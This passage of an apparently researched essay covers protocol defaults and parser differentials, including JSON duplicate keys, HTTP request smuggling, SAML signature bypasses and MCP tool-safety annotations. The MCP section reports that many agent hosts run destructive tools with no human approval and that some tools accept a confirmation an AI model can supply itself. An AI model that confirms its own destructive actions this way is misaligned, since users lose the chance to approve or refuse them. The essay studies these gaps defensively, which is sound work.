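| reject the ambiguous value | libcurl 7.28.1 | programs that can't handle the error | programs running with an older libcurl |
| give it the safe meaning | libcurl 7.66.0 | very little, since 1 had already lost its old meaning | the same code on a libcurl from before the ban |
| change the default | `SameSite` | sites that relied on the old default, such as some logins | users of browsers with the old default |
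| require an explicit value | `android:exported` | updates to an app, until its developer adds the value | apps that still target an earlier Android |

Changing the default is the only one of these repairs that protects people whose software never specified the setting. It is also the most disruptive, because it affects sites that followed the old rules. The DMARC change similarly affects owners of old records with `pct=10`, but it included no exception to soften the effect.

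Requiring an explicit value causes the least harm to users. The failure appears on the programmer's computer with an explanation, and apps already on people's phones continue to run. But this works only where a check can reject the software before anyone uses it. A browser that refused every cookie without `SameSite` would have broken far more logins than the new default did, and the failures would usually have appeared to visitors who couldn't fix them. A program that receives messages from strangers, such as an AI agent reading tool descriptions that lack safety labels, also needs a rule for the missing value.

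The values a setting accepts matter as much as whether programs must set it. Android's setting accepts only true and false, and both mean what they appear to mean. If libcurl had required every program to set `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` in 2012 but kept 1 as a debugging option, more PHP programmers would probably have written `true`, and the default would have protected fewer of them.

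## Why do two parsers read one message differently?

A message can also give the same setting twice, with different values. A program's parser turns the message's bytes into names and values, and two parsers may pick different values for the repeated name. This kind of parser differential is dangerous when one program checks the message and another acts on it, because the second program then uses a value the first did not approve. Each program may work well when tested alone.

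### One name, two values

An office canteen receives this order in JSON:

`{"guest": "Kim", "meal": "soup", "meal": "salad"}`

One program compares the meal with Kim's allergies, and another prints the order for the kitchen. What each program sees depends on its parser:

| Parser's rule for a repeated name | Meal it reports |
|---|---|
| keep the first value | soup |
| keep the last value | salad |
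| keep all values | soup and salad |
| reject the object | none, only an error |

If the allergy program keeps the last value and the kitchen's program keeps the first, the allergy program approves the salad but the kitchen serves Kim the soup. A parser that keeps all values leaves the choice to the program that called it.

The current IETF standard for JSON, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017), states that names in an object "SHOULD be unique" and warns that software receiving duplicates behaves unpredictably. According to the RFC, many programs report only the last value, others report an error, and some report every pair. Some programs also keep only the first value, a behavior the RFC doesn't list. The database MySQL did this until 2017, when *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects* (Hatlen, 2017) proposed keeping the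 last value instead. MySQL adopted the change in version 8.0.3.

Under RFC 8259, a parser MUST accept every text that fits the JSON grammar, and the grammar allows repeated names. Read literally, this means that a parser that rejects the canteen order for its duplicate names violates the standard, even though the RFC lists reporting an error among the usual behaviors and doesn't object to it. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, a Dartmouth College study by Ali and Smith, blames the specification for these differentials because it treats duplicates as valid, sets no order of precedence, and requires parsers to accept them.

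### Why SHOULD never became MUST

The sentence about unique names goes back to the first JSON RFC, which Douglas Crockford wrote in 2006. Five years later, Erlang programmers were debating how to handle duplicates, and one of them asked Crockford about it. O'Keefe (2011), in *JSON*, told the others that Crockford's answer was "The RFC SHOULD have said MUST". O'Keefe concluded that it shouldn't matter much what a parser did with duplicates, since JSON data should never contain them. That is reasonable when senders follow the rule, but a security check also has to handle messages from people who want it to fail.

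*JSON Lesson* (2013), a blog post by Tim Bray, who later edited RFC 8259, compares the three definitions of JSON at the time, which treated duplicate keys differently. The json.org website didn't mention them, the existing RFC advised against them, and the JavaScript standard had later values overwrite earlier ones.

While the IETF was revising the RFC that year, Crockford (2013) complained in *JSON Duplicate Keys* that some people had read SHOULD as "DON'T HAVE TO", but thought it was too late to change the word to MUST. He suggested a compromise in which a parser SHOULD reject duplicates and, if it doesn't, MUST take the last value. Two parsers could still behave differently under this rule, but the canteen would be safe because either one of the programs would stop the order or both would read "salad".

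The working group didn't agree on one rule. In July 2013 its chairs, Paul Hoffman and Matt Miller, proposed that each parser follow one of a few documented options. The most common suggestions were to report an error, the last value or all values. Bray accepted this summary in *Questions regarding duplicate names* (2013), and RFC 8259 describes the same three behaviors.

Some formats built on JSON are stricter. RFC 7515, the 2015 standard behind signed JSON Web Tokens, requires names in a token's header to be unique and parsers to either reject duplicates or take the last one, which is almost exactly Crockford's compromise. The general JSON standard, RFC 8259, has not changed. In October 2025, a reader reported that it contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that doesn't require unique names. A reviewer rejected the report the next day, according to the RFC Editor. The two standards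 agree on the grammar, and RFC 8259 notes that ECMA-404 allows practices that RFC 8259 advises against.

### Two parsers inside one database

CouchDB, a database that stores its records as JSON, had one JSON parser for its Erlang code and another for its JavaScript code. It used both on the records that define users and their roles. Users must not be able to give themselves roles, so CouchDB checked each change to a user record. If a record listed roles twice, the check used the second list, but CouchDB used the first when it later decided what the user could do. An ordinary user could therefore become an administrator.

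Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) rates the flaw as critical and lists every earlier version as affected. The developers fixed it by making the Erlang parser take the last value when a key is duplicated, as the JavaScript parser already did.

The JSON standard contributed to this flaw by allowing both behaviors. But CouchDB's developers controlled both parsers and could have compared them, whereas programmers at two different companies would have had only the standard to rely on. The repair works only inside CouchDB, so another program that checks records before they reach the database can still read them differently if it keeps the first value. RFC 8259 appeared a month after CouchDB's notice and gave the same advice on duplicates as the version it replaced.

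### Where does an HTTP request end?

Web requests usually pass through several servers. A proxy may block dangerous requests or answer requests for common pages from stored copies, and it forwards the rest to the server that runs the website. Proxies often send many users' requests over one connection, so every server on the path has to agree on where each request ends.

HTTP/1.1 has two ways to state the length of a request's body. The `Content-Length` header gives the total number of bytes. The header `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` means that the body comes in pieces, each preceded by its own length, with a piece of length zero at the end. A sender could transmit the 11 bytes of "hello world" with `Content-Length: 11`, or as pieces of 6 and 5 bytes followed by the zero-length piece. It needs the second method when the total length isn't available in advance.

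If a request has both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header, and they imply different lengths, two servers may place the end of the request at different points. Bytes that the proxy treated as the tail of one request become the start of a new request at the next server, and the proxy never checked that request. Security researchers call this request smuggling and first documented it in 2005.

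The HTTP standard has had a rule for this case since before then:

| Standard | What a receiver does with a request that has both headers |
|---|---|
| RFC 2616 (1999) | MUST ignore `Content-Length` |
| RFC 7230 (2014) | lets `Transfer-Encoding` override `Content-Length`, and "ought to" handle the message as an error; a proxy that forwards it MUST first remove `Content-Length` |
| RFC 9112 (2022) | MAY reject the request or use `Transfer-Encoding` alone; a server MUST close the connection after responding |

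All three standards also forbid sending both `Content-Length` and `Transfer-Encoding`. `Transfer-Encoding` takes precedence in all of them, but the later standards treat a message with both headers as a possible attack. RFC 9112 lets a server either reject such a request or process it using `Transfer-Encoding` alone. This choice is harmless because neither option uses `Content-Length`.

*Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) lists three reasons why servers still disagree: a server may predate the precedence rule, it may accept a disguised `Transfer-Encoding` header that the other server ignores, or it may accept a duplicated or malformed field. The first reason probably explains little, since the rule is more than 25 years old. The other two involve headers that break the rules, which the older text didn't fully cover. For example, RFC 2616 didn't specify what a receiver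 should do with two `Content-Length` headers that gave different numbers. RFC 7230 made this an error. It also required a server to reject a request whose `Transfer-Encoding` doesn't end in "chunked", so a server that falls back on `Content-Length` in that case violates the standard.

The current text therefore covers the best-known cases of smuggling, and servers that disagree about them are mostly not following it. Other parts of a request are less clear. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu et al., 2025) gives the example of an address that ends in `/account/1234`. A proxy can't determine whether this means the "account" page with the parameter 1234 or a separate object with that full name, and no rule about message length would help. If the proxy picks the wrong meaning, it may store one user's private page as though it were a public file.

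### What persists in HTTP

James Kettle, research director at the security company PortSwigger, thinks that repairing individual servers will never be enough to stop request smuggling. *HTTP/1.1 must die*, his August 2025 paper, reports flaws at Akamai, Cloudflare and Netlify that exposed tens of millions of websites, after companies had spent six years trying to stop such attacks. Kettle blames the protocol itself because it turns minor programming errors into serious security failures, and he recommends moving to HTTP/2.

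Topcuoglu and colleagues agree that the basic form of smuggling doesn't work in HTTP/2 or HTTP/3. But parsers still disagree over addresses and host names, the newer protocols have introduced new opportunities for attack, and nearly every server still supports HTTP/1.

A year later, Kettle built an AI system to look for new variants. It read 138 technical specifications, split them into 15,000 fragments, and generated 30,000 test ideas from them. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the system confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems among websites whose owners had authorized testing. Kettle traced the failures to faults in widely used products. The results show that disagreements between servers were still common in 2026, but not how many of the faults began with unclear wording.

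Topcuoglu and colleagues propose a defense that works even if the standard stays ambiguous. Each server adds a record of how it read the sensitive parts of a request: the address, the host name, and the length of the body. The next server compares this record with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ. HTTP already requires servers to forward headers they don't recognize, so the scheme can work even when some servers on the path don't support it. The team built versions for Apache, NGINX, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare.

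### A login library with two XML parsers

SAML is a standard that lets employees log in to many websites through one company account. The company's login service identifies the user in a statement written in XML, a text format for structured data. The user's browser carries this statement to the website, so the login service signs it to keep the user from changing the name.

The signature doesn't cover the statement directly. The login service computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the statement, puts it in a block called `SignedInfo`, and signs that block. The website has to make two comparisons:

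1. It hashes the statement and compares the result with the hash in `SignedInfo`.
2. It checks that the signature is valid for `SignedInfo`.

Both comparisons must use the same `SignedInfo`. Otherwise, the signature proves nothing about the statement.

Ruby-saml, a library that many websites use for SAML, had two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. It read one side of each comparison with each parser:

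| Comparison | Read with Nokogiri | Read with REXML |
|---|---|---|
| hash | the statement | the expected hash |
| signature | `SignedInfo` | the signature |

The two parsers could find different signature blocks in the same document. Both comparisons might then succeed even though the hash that matched the statement was not the one the login service had signed. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that a person with one valid signature from an organization could log in as any of its users. GitHub found the flaw while deciding whether to adopt the library, and also found that GitLab was vulnerable.

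GitHub's article describes SAML with XML signatures as so confusing that it is "probably best to disregard the specifications". The two-stage check does make this kind of mistake easy. A simpler format, in which the signature covers the user's name directly, would have made it less likely.

Even so, the library's design was mostly responsible. Ruby-saml had already extracted `SignedInfo` with Nokogiri to check the signature. GitHub points out that if it had taken the expected hash from that same block, it would have been secure even with two parsers. The XML standard requires a parser to stop normal processing when a document is malformed, but Nokogiri recorded the errors and continued. Checking for those errors would have stopped at least one of the known attacks.

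Researchers reported the first attack on November 4, 2024. Eight days later, a second attack defeated the planned fix. Removing one parser would have broken programs that depended on it, so the repair, released in version 1.18.0 on March 12, 2025, kept both. An older line of the library, up to version 1.12.4, got an incomplete repair, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025).

Later discoveries strengthen the case against the format. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* describes further parser inconsistencies in SAML libraries for Ruby and PHP, and attributes them to the outdated XML technology that SAML depends on. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) traces a flaw in the JavaScript library Node-SAML to a parser differential combined with a departure from the rules for canonicalization, which puts XML into a standard form before hashing. Node-SAML broke a written rule, so the specification's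 wording was not directly at fault. But libraries in three languages failed at the same task, so the difficulty of the format is probably a common cause.

### Eight causes in the Dartmouth survey

Ali and Smith examined 18 known parser differentials whose causes they could establish from public information, and sorted them into eight groups:

| Cause | Examples | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
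| programming bug | 3 | Android's signature checker misread a length as a negative number |
| ambiguous delimiter | 3 | one part of a browser treated a special character as the end of an address, and another part read on |
| higher-order differential | 1 | Zoom's server and app split bytes into characters differently, and so found different XML messages |
| different standard forms | 1 | two web servers simplified the same address in different ways |
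| ignored meaning | 1 | a GitLab proxy ignored a header that changed the type of request, but the server behind it obeyed |
| ambiguous meaning | 4 | JSON parsers chose different values for a repeated name |
| human interaction | 4 | a file's name looked like part of the warning that displayed it |
| ambiguous specification | 1 | developers disagreed about whether the host part of an email address may contain an underscore |

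Only one example is filed under ambiguous specifications, but unclear specifications also contributed to others. Ali and Smith blame the specification for the JSON case too. The ZIP format allowed an archive to contain two files with the same name and had no rule about which to use. Android apps come in ZIP archives, which Android read with two parsers. When two files shared a name, one parser kept the first and the other kept the last, so Android could check one file and install another.

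The underscore dispute, by contrast, comes from having to combine several documents, which confuses people even if each document is clear. A programmer who writes an email parser has to combine the rules for email, domain names and host names, and domain names may contain underscores but host names may not.

Ali and Smith chose the examples to illustrate the causes, and some examples fit several groups, so the counts don't show how common each cause is.

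### Can a program prove that two parsers agree?

The survey starts from a simple model in which two parsers differ if both accept the same valid input but build different parse trees, meaning that they group its parts differently. For example, one parser may read 8 − 3 − 2 as (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, and another as 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7.

A grammar is a set of rules that generates the valid inputs. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they accept the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also build matching trees. Parsers need strong equivalence to agree. For context-free grammars, a broad class that covers many data formats, no method can decide weak equivalence in every case. Strong equivalence is easier, thanks to a trick that Ali and Smith take from earlier work:

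1. Change each rule so that it puts brackets around whatever it produces. The two readings above become [[8 − 3] − 2] and [8 − [3 − 2]].
2. The original grammars are strongly equivalent exactly when the bracketed ones are weakly equivalent, because any difference in grouping now appears in the text itself.
3. Bracketed grammars are deterministic, and weak equivalence is decidable for deterministic grammars.

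A program could therefore decide, in principle, whether two such grammars ever lead to different trees, but the survey's examples show why this isn't enough. Many differentials arise from inputs outside L, which both parsers should have rejected. In the GitLab case, both programs could build the same tree and still disagree about what a header meant. Real parsers also rarely follow a written grammar. Ali and Smith found one that used a text-search tool to look for a keyword.

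### Should programs accept imperfect input?

Parsers often accept invalid input on purpose. The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised programs to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive, which became known as the robustness principle. This advice immediately follows an acknowledgment that people might interpret the specification differently, so the principle was partly a remedy for unclear text.

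There is a good case for tolerating errors. Every specification has faults, and a working protocol with an imperfect specification is far more useful than a perfect specification that nobody has implemented. Many devices rarely or never receive updates, so their errors persist, and a program that rejects them mostly harms its own users. For instance, when libcurl began to reject the value 1, it broke scripts that fetched pages without any certificate.

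Strict rejection can also spread a fault. BGP, the Internet's routing protocol, used to require a router that received an invalid update to close its connection to the neighbor that sent it. This removed every route learned from that neighbor, including the valid ones, even though the neighbor might only have forwarded another router's mistake. In August 2010, RIPE NCC and Duke University announced a route with an unusual but valid attribute as an experiment. Some Cisco routers corrupted the attribute before forwarding it, and their neighbors closed the connections as the standard required, which disrupted traffic in parts of the Internet.

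The strongest argument against the principle comes from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises the IETF. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), agree that software should survive errors and attacks. They object to silently accepting input that the specification does not provide for, because this entrenches faults:

1. A program with a fault is released, and others tolerate its messages.
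2. The fault causes no visible trouble, so nobody repairs it.
3. New programs have to tolerate it as well, or they won't work with the old ones.
4. The fault becomes part of the protocol in practice, whatever the specification requires.

One of their examples comes from TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS connections. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's first message ended with an empty extension, which TLS allows. Client developers had to learn about this bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

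Thomson and Schinazi think protocols settle into one of two stable states. If most programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. If most are tolerant, new programs have to be tolerant too. They recommend clear rules for invalid input, error messages that reach someone who can fix the problem, and regular updates to the specification.

The security researchers Pothamsetty and Mateti made a similar complaint in 2006. In *A Case for Exploit-Robust and Attack-Aware Protocol RFCs*, they observe that RFCs describe correct messages in detail but often have no rule for incorrect ones, and that programmers treat the omission as "design freedom". They want each RFC to specify whether a program should drop an illegal message, close the connection or send an error. They would rather change the specifications than train programmers, because far fewer people write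 specifications.

The IAB approved RFC 9413 by a broad majority but not unanimously, because some people in the IETF doubted that its advice applied in every situation. Thomson and Schinazi limit the advice to software that can be updated, and warn that excluding too many programs may split a protocol into incompatible groups.

BGP shows that a standard can specify error handling precisely without requiring a drastic response. Many routers had ignored the rule to close the connection after an error and instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. In 2015, RFC 7606 made this kind of response official and specified which action to take for each type of error.

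Whether to reject an ambiguous message seems to depend on what happens when the message is lost. If either program in the canteen rejects the ambiguous order, Kim has to order again but doesn't get a meal that nobody checked. Similarly, a user whose login is rejected has to try again, but nobody gets in unchecked. Routing is different because discarding a message can remove a protection. For example, nearly 2,000 prefixes would lose RPKI protection if validators enforced their strict encoding rule.

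### Must-understand markers

Parsers also handle unrecognized extensions differently: a tolerant parser ignores the extension, while a strict one rejects the whole message. Neither rule suits every extension, because a receiver can safely ignore a company's logo in a certificate but not a limit on what the certificate may be used for. Only the sender can determine whether an unrecognized extension is safe to ignore.

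A must-understand marker lets the sender tell the receiver whether an unrecognized element is safe to ignore. The critical flag on X.509 certificate extensions is such a marker. A receiver may ignore an extension it doesn't recognize only if the flag is off. RFC 5280, the general certificate standard for the Internet, also requires a receiver to reject a certificate with a critical extension that it recognizes but can't process.

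Ignoring an unmarked extension differs from the tolerance that RFC 9413 criticizes. Thomson and Schinazi favor extension rules that are clear from the start, because receivers then already know how to handle a new extension.

The critical flag is protective when set to true but defaults to false, so a restriction gets lenient treatment if the issuer forgets to mark it as critical.

Issuers may also leave the flag off deliberately so that older software doesn't reject their certificates. The name constraints extension limits the domains for which a certificate authority can issue certificates, and RFC 5280 requires issuers to mark it as critical. Some widely used software did not support the extension and would have rejected every certificate that depended on it. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for authorities that issue website certificates, therefore allowed a non-critical version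 until support improved. Programs that supported the extension enforced the limit, while others ignored it.

The marker also works only if receivers enforce it, and fast-jwt did not. It can also be unclear whether a program "understands" a critical extension when it relies on a library to recognize it, as rpki-client did with OpenSSL.

A protocol can include a marker that tells receivers to disregard a message if they don't understand part of it. The marker works best if it is in the first version, because older receivers will ignore one added later. DMARC has no such marker, so a domain owner testing a policy with `p=reject; t=y` can't tell older mail systems to disregard the whole record, and those systems apply the full policy.

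However, must-understand markers don't help with duplicates. Both canteen programs recognize "meal", but they still need a rule for which one to serve when a message contains more than one.

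## Do agent protocols repeat these faults?

AI agents act through tools, which are functions that other programs provide. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as `delete_file`. An MCP host is the application a person works in, such as a coding assistant. It runs the AI model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. Different developers usually write the host and the server, with only the specification in common.

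In MCP, a server can attach four safety flags, called tool annotations, to each tool. Unlike the invented `disable_check`, every flag has a default, which is always the cautious value. Hosts still treat identical flags differently, mainly because the specification defines what the flags mean but requires hosts to do very little in response.

### Four hints with mixed polarity

The annotations date from the March 2025 version of MCP. All four are optional, and their names end in "Hint" because nothing guarantees that they are accurate.

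| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does | true | true |

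*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, calls these defaults "deliberately cautious". A host should assume that an unlabeled tool can change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

None of the names contains a negative, but the cautious value is false for two hints and true for the other two. The rule "false is safe" therefore fails here, as it does for the Windows printer settings. If a developer sets all four hints to false for `delete_file`, the first and third values are cautious, but the other two describe a tool that only adds things and stays within a closed system.

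### Nine combinations of two hints

`destructiveHint` separates harmful changes from harmless ones, so it has meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false. Each of these two hints can be true, false or absent, which gives nine cases:

| | `destructiveHint` true | `destructiveHint` false | `destructiveHint` absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **`readOnlyHint` true** | read-only | read-only | read-only |
| **`readOnlyHint` false** | possibly destructive | additive | possibly destructive |
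| **`readOnlyHint` absent** | possibly destructive | additive | possibly destructive |

Three cases are read-only, four are possibly destructive, and two are additive, as with a tool that adds an event to a calendar. The second and third rows match because an absent `readOnlyHint` counts as false.

The top left cell describes a contradictory tool, labeled both read-only and destructive. Under MCP's rule, a host ignores the destructive label. Library documentation varies in how firmly it states this. *Struct ToolAnnotations*, from a third-party Rust library, describes the destructive hint as "only meaningful" when the tool is not read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the official C# library, calls the hint "most relevant" in that case, so a programmer could reasonably decide to heed it for a read-only tool too.

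The bottom right cell is the most common in practice. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers from the official registry that run on a user's own computer, and tried to start each one once. Of the 195 that started, 194 offered at least one tool. On 72 of those servers every tool had annotations, and on the other 122 none did, which suggests that developers either know about annotations or don't, and rarely consider them tool by tool. In all, 1,626 of the 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations, so for most tools, whether a person gets to approve a deletion depends on how the host handles a missing value.

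### What hosts do with the labels

According to the maintainers' post, clients "vary in how strictly they honor the pessimistic defaults". Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured this variation in 41 popular open-source hosts. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent read each host's source code to trace what happens to an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent, from a different company, repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same result each time.

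| Default behavior | Hosts |
|---|---|
| asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| decides from the annotations | 1 |
| lets a language model decide | 1 |
| has no approval step | 32 |

Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, used `destructiveHint` to decide whether to ask for confirmation. In 39 of the 41 hosts, the hint changed nothing because the host either asks regardless or never asks. This fits poorly with the maintainers' post, which lists confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. Both may be true if few hosts use annotations at all.

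Codex CLI asks unless a tool's labels make it read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. The code editor VS Code asks unless the tool is marked read-only or its server runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Gemini CLI asks before every call, and the coding assistant Cline never asks. From these rules one can work out what happens to four differently labeled tools on a server outside a sandbox:

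| Labels on the tool | VS Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | asks | asks | asks | runs |
| read-only true, destructive false | runs | runs | asks | runs |
| read-only true, destructive true | runs | asks | asks | runs |
| destructive false, open-world false | asks | runs | asks | runs |

The third row is the contradictory combination from the earlier table. VS Code follows MCP's rule and goes by `readOnlyHint`, while Codex CLI acts on the `destructiveHint` warning. The fourth row shows the `delete_file` tool whose author set every hint to false. VS Code stops the tool because it isn't marked read-only, and Codex CLI runs it.

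Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, found a similar split among 1,723 applications on GitHub. Only 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until someone approves it. NextChat, for instance, sends the model's request straight to the tool and writes a line in a log, while ChatMCP shows a dialog the user must answer. Yao and colleagues found that eight of their 25 applications (32%) had a rule-based step by default. The two figures measure different things, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues looked for one that is on by default.

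Hosts without an approval step don't clearly violate the specification. Under it, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but a SHOULD permits exceptions for good reason. The defaults describe the tool, not the host's duty, so a host can classify an unlabeled tool as possibly destructive, as MCP prescribes, and still run it without approval. This is a fork in Dang and colleagues' terms, because the text allows both "run after approval" and "run without approval".

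Many developers choose the second branch deliberately. According to the maintainers, people who build autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has. SDK developers also choose it because the programmer who uses the SDK decides how the finished application treats its users. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert one, always off by default. This division of labor is sensible if the programmer knows about it, but neither study checked whether programmers do.

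### How much would honoring the defaults change?

Yao and colleagues paired the hosts with 269 destructive tools from a sample of registry servers, weighted to represent all the tools their search had flagged. In 60.7% of the pairs where the host was an application, the call would run with no enforced human approval. If every host asked for approval unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, as MCP's defaults imply, the share would fall to 5.4%. Including the destructive tools that the search missed raises the 5.4% to at least 10.6%.

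Users would also see more approval prompts. Among tools that the search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of host and tool pairs that require user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Better labels would reduce this share, but only if authors add them. These percentages cover host and tool pairs under default settings, so they don't measure how often real users face an unapproved deletion. They also exclude closed-source products. When the team added seven of those, based on their documentation, the 60.7% figure fell to 47.5%.

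The 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose labels make them look safe, though some of those labels may be correct under MCP's definition. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, run arbitrary commands, send messages or move money. MCP sets a default for the hint but doesn't clearly define "destructive". It contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email arguably only adds something. An author could therefore defensibly label `send_email` with `destructiveHint: false`, and a host that uses the hint to decide when to ask the user for approval may then send the email without asking.

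### When the server cannot ask

A server can also ask for approval itself, by sending a question that the host shows to the user. MCP calls this elicitation. Many hosts don't support it, and the specification has no rule for whether the server should then proceed or refuse, so developers have implemented both.

Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question:

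- 100 accept a confirmation value that the AI model can supply by itself;
- 30 go ahead;
- 38 refuse.

So 130 of the 168 can run without a human decision. One server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Its developers relied on hosts to request confirmation, but most of the 41 hosts don't request it.

Refusing in every case would not work well either. If every destructive tool required confirmation through elicitation and refused without it, 79.4% of pairs across the 41 hosts would end in a refusal. In 14.4% of all pairs, the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host, because it cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest a new field for hosts to declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has been asked. This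 field would be another safety flag, and the specification would need to define its polarity and default.

The version of MCP released in July 2026 makes it easier for some servers to ask users for input. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a new pattern in which the server answers a call with "input required" and the host repeats the call with the user's reply attached, so the server no longer has to hold a connection open. Supabase, a database company, says in the announcement that it plans to use this pattern to confirm queries that would delete data. However, Yao and colleagues estimate that support for elicitation in every host would lower the unapproved share for applications only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because few destructive tools use it.

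### When a call gets lost

The July version also raises a question about `idempotentHint`. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the host can't tell whether the tool has already acted. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists three options for an agent's software in this case: issue the call again, treat it as done, or try to undo it. For a payment tool without annotations, MCP's default is that a second call has a further effect, so repeating the call might pay twice.

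Yet the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) states that after a broken response stream, clients "MUST re-issue" the lost request with a new identifier. One programmer could read this as an order to repeat every lost call, and another as a rule about how to repeat a call if the client decides to. The second reading is more plausible because the sentence belongs to an item about removing the means to resume a stream. Under the first reading, `idempotentHint` would also have no purpose in this situation.

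In the same changelog, the maintainers define precisely what one missing value means. Every result now has to include a `resultType` field, which older servers don't send. If the field is absent from an older server's result, clients MUST treat that result as "complete".

### False values that disappeared in Go

Some servers correctly set a hint to false but never sent it, because of how Go writes JSON. A Go programmer can mark a field so that the encoder omits it when it is empty. The encoder treats a false boolean as empty, so it omits even an explicit false. The remedy is a pointer, which can refer to true, false, or nothing. The encoder then omits the field only when the pointer refers to nothing.

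The independent library mcp-go stored all four hints as plain variables until a repair in May 2025. Because MCP's defaults have mixed polarity, the same fault had two different effects:

| Author sets | Library sends | Host assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: false` | nothing | false | meaning kept |
| `destructiveHint: false` | nothing | true | meaning reversed |
| `idempotentHint: false` | nothing | false | meaning kept |
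| `openWorldHint: false` | nothing | true | meaning reversed |

A tool that adds calendar events, with `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` both false, therefore arrived as possibly destructive. This mistake was on the safe side because each default is the cautious value, so losing a label can make a tool look more dangerous but never less. Users might still face needless prompts and perhaps learn to approve them without reading.

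MCP's official Go SDK had a milder fault. It used pointers for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` but plain booleans for the other two hints, so it left those two out when they were false, which is also their default. This makes no difference to a host that follows MCP, but it matters to one that requires explicit values, a problem the SDK's developers ran into. A proposed addition to their list of design regrets recommends pointers for all four hints because some clients require every field to be set.

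The list, Model Context Protocol's *Rough edges*, explains that such oversights can't be fixed until a second major version because the fixes would break existing programs. It also describes a related fault with a missing value. If a server author leaves the SDK's list of capabilities unset, perhaps expecting to advertise none, the SDK advertises logging. To advertise nothing, the author has to supply an empty list.

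The Go habit would be more dangerous on the receiving side. A host that stored `destructiveHint` in a plain variable and didn't insert the default would treat every unlabeled tool as additive, which is the mistake Program B makes in the file-sharing example. The official SDK avoids this by using a pointer, which can represent "absent", provided that the host's programmer then treats "absent" as true. The C# library takes the same approach and documents what a client should assume for each hint when the value is null.

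### OpenAI requires explicit values

OpenAI requires developers who offer tools through ChatGPT to set three of MCP's hints explicitly instead of relying on the defaults. Its *Reference* marks `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` as "Required" and only `idempotentHint` as optional. In the later guidelines in *Plugins*, OpenAI asks for a detailed justification of each of the three and warns that incorrect or missing labels are a common reason for rejecting a submission.

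As with Android's rule for `exported`, the developer learns about a missing value before the tool reaches users. Requiring a written justification goes further than Android's rule, because a developer who has to defend `destructiveHint: false` is less likely to have chosen it carelessly. A server can also meet MCP's requirements but not OpenAI's. One built with the official Go SDK might have set `readOnlyHint: false` and still failed because the SDK dropped the value.

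OpenAI's own sample code omits two required hints, and developers who copy it will omit them too. The sample appears right below the table of required hints and defines a tool that lists saved recipes, but it sets only `readOnlyHint: true`. Under MCP, the missing `destructiveHint` doesn't matter for a read-only tool, but without `openWorldHint`, a tool that lists the user's own recipes counts as reaching the outside world.

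In three discussions on OpenAI's forum, developers describe their experience with the rule. These user reports are stronger evidence that developers were confused than that ChatGPT was faulty.

- Hyunje_kim, in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a rejection that demanded true or false, "not null", for every tool, and asks whether this includes the optional `idempotentHint`. A reply, apparently from someone involved in the reviews, was that it shouldn't be required but is strongly recommended. The user also suspected a genuine error, since one tool with a read-only label created sessions on a server.
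- In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a developer had set `readOnlyHint` to true, but ChatGPT displayed a "write" badge and asked for permission at each call. A second user reported the same. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread.
- In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), the submission form claimed that the three hints were missing although the developer had set them. A follow-up traced the problem to the developer's own code, which had placed the hints one level too deep. A host that silently applied the defaults would have hidden this mistake, and the form exposed it.

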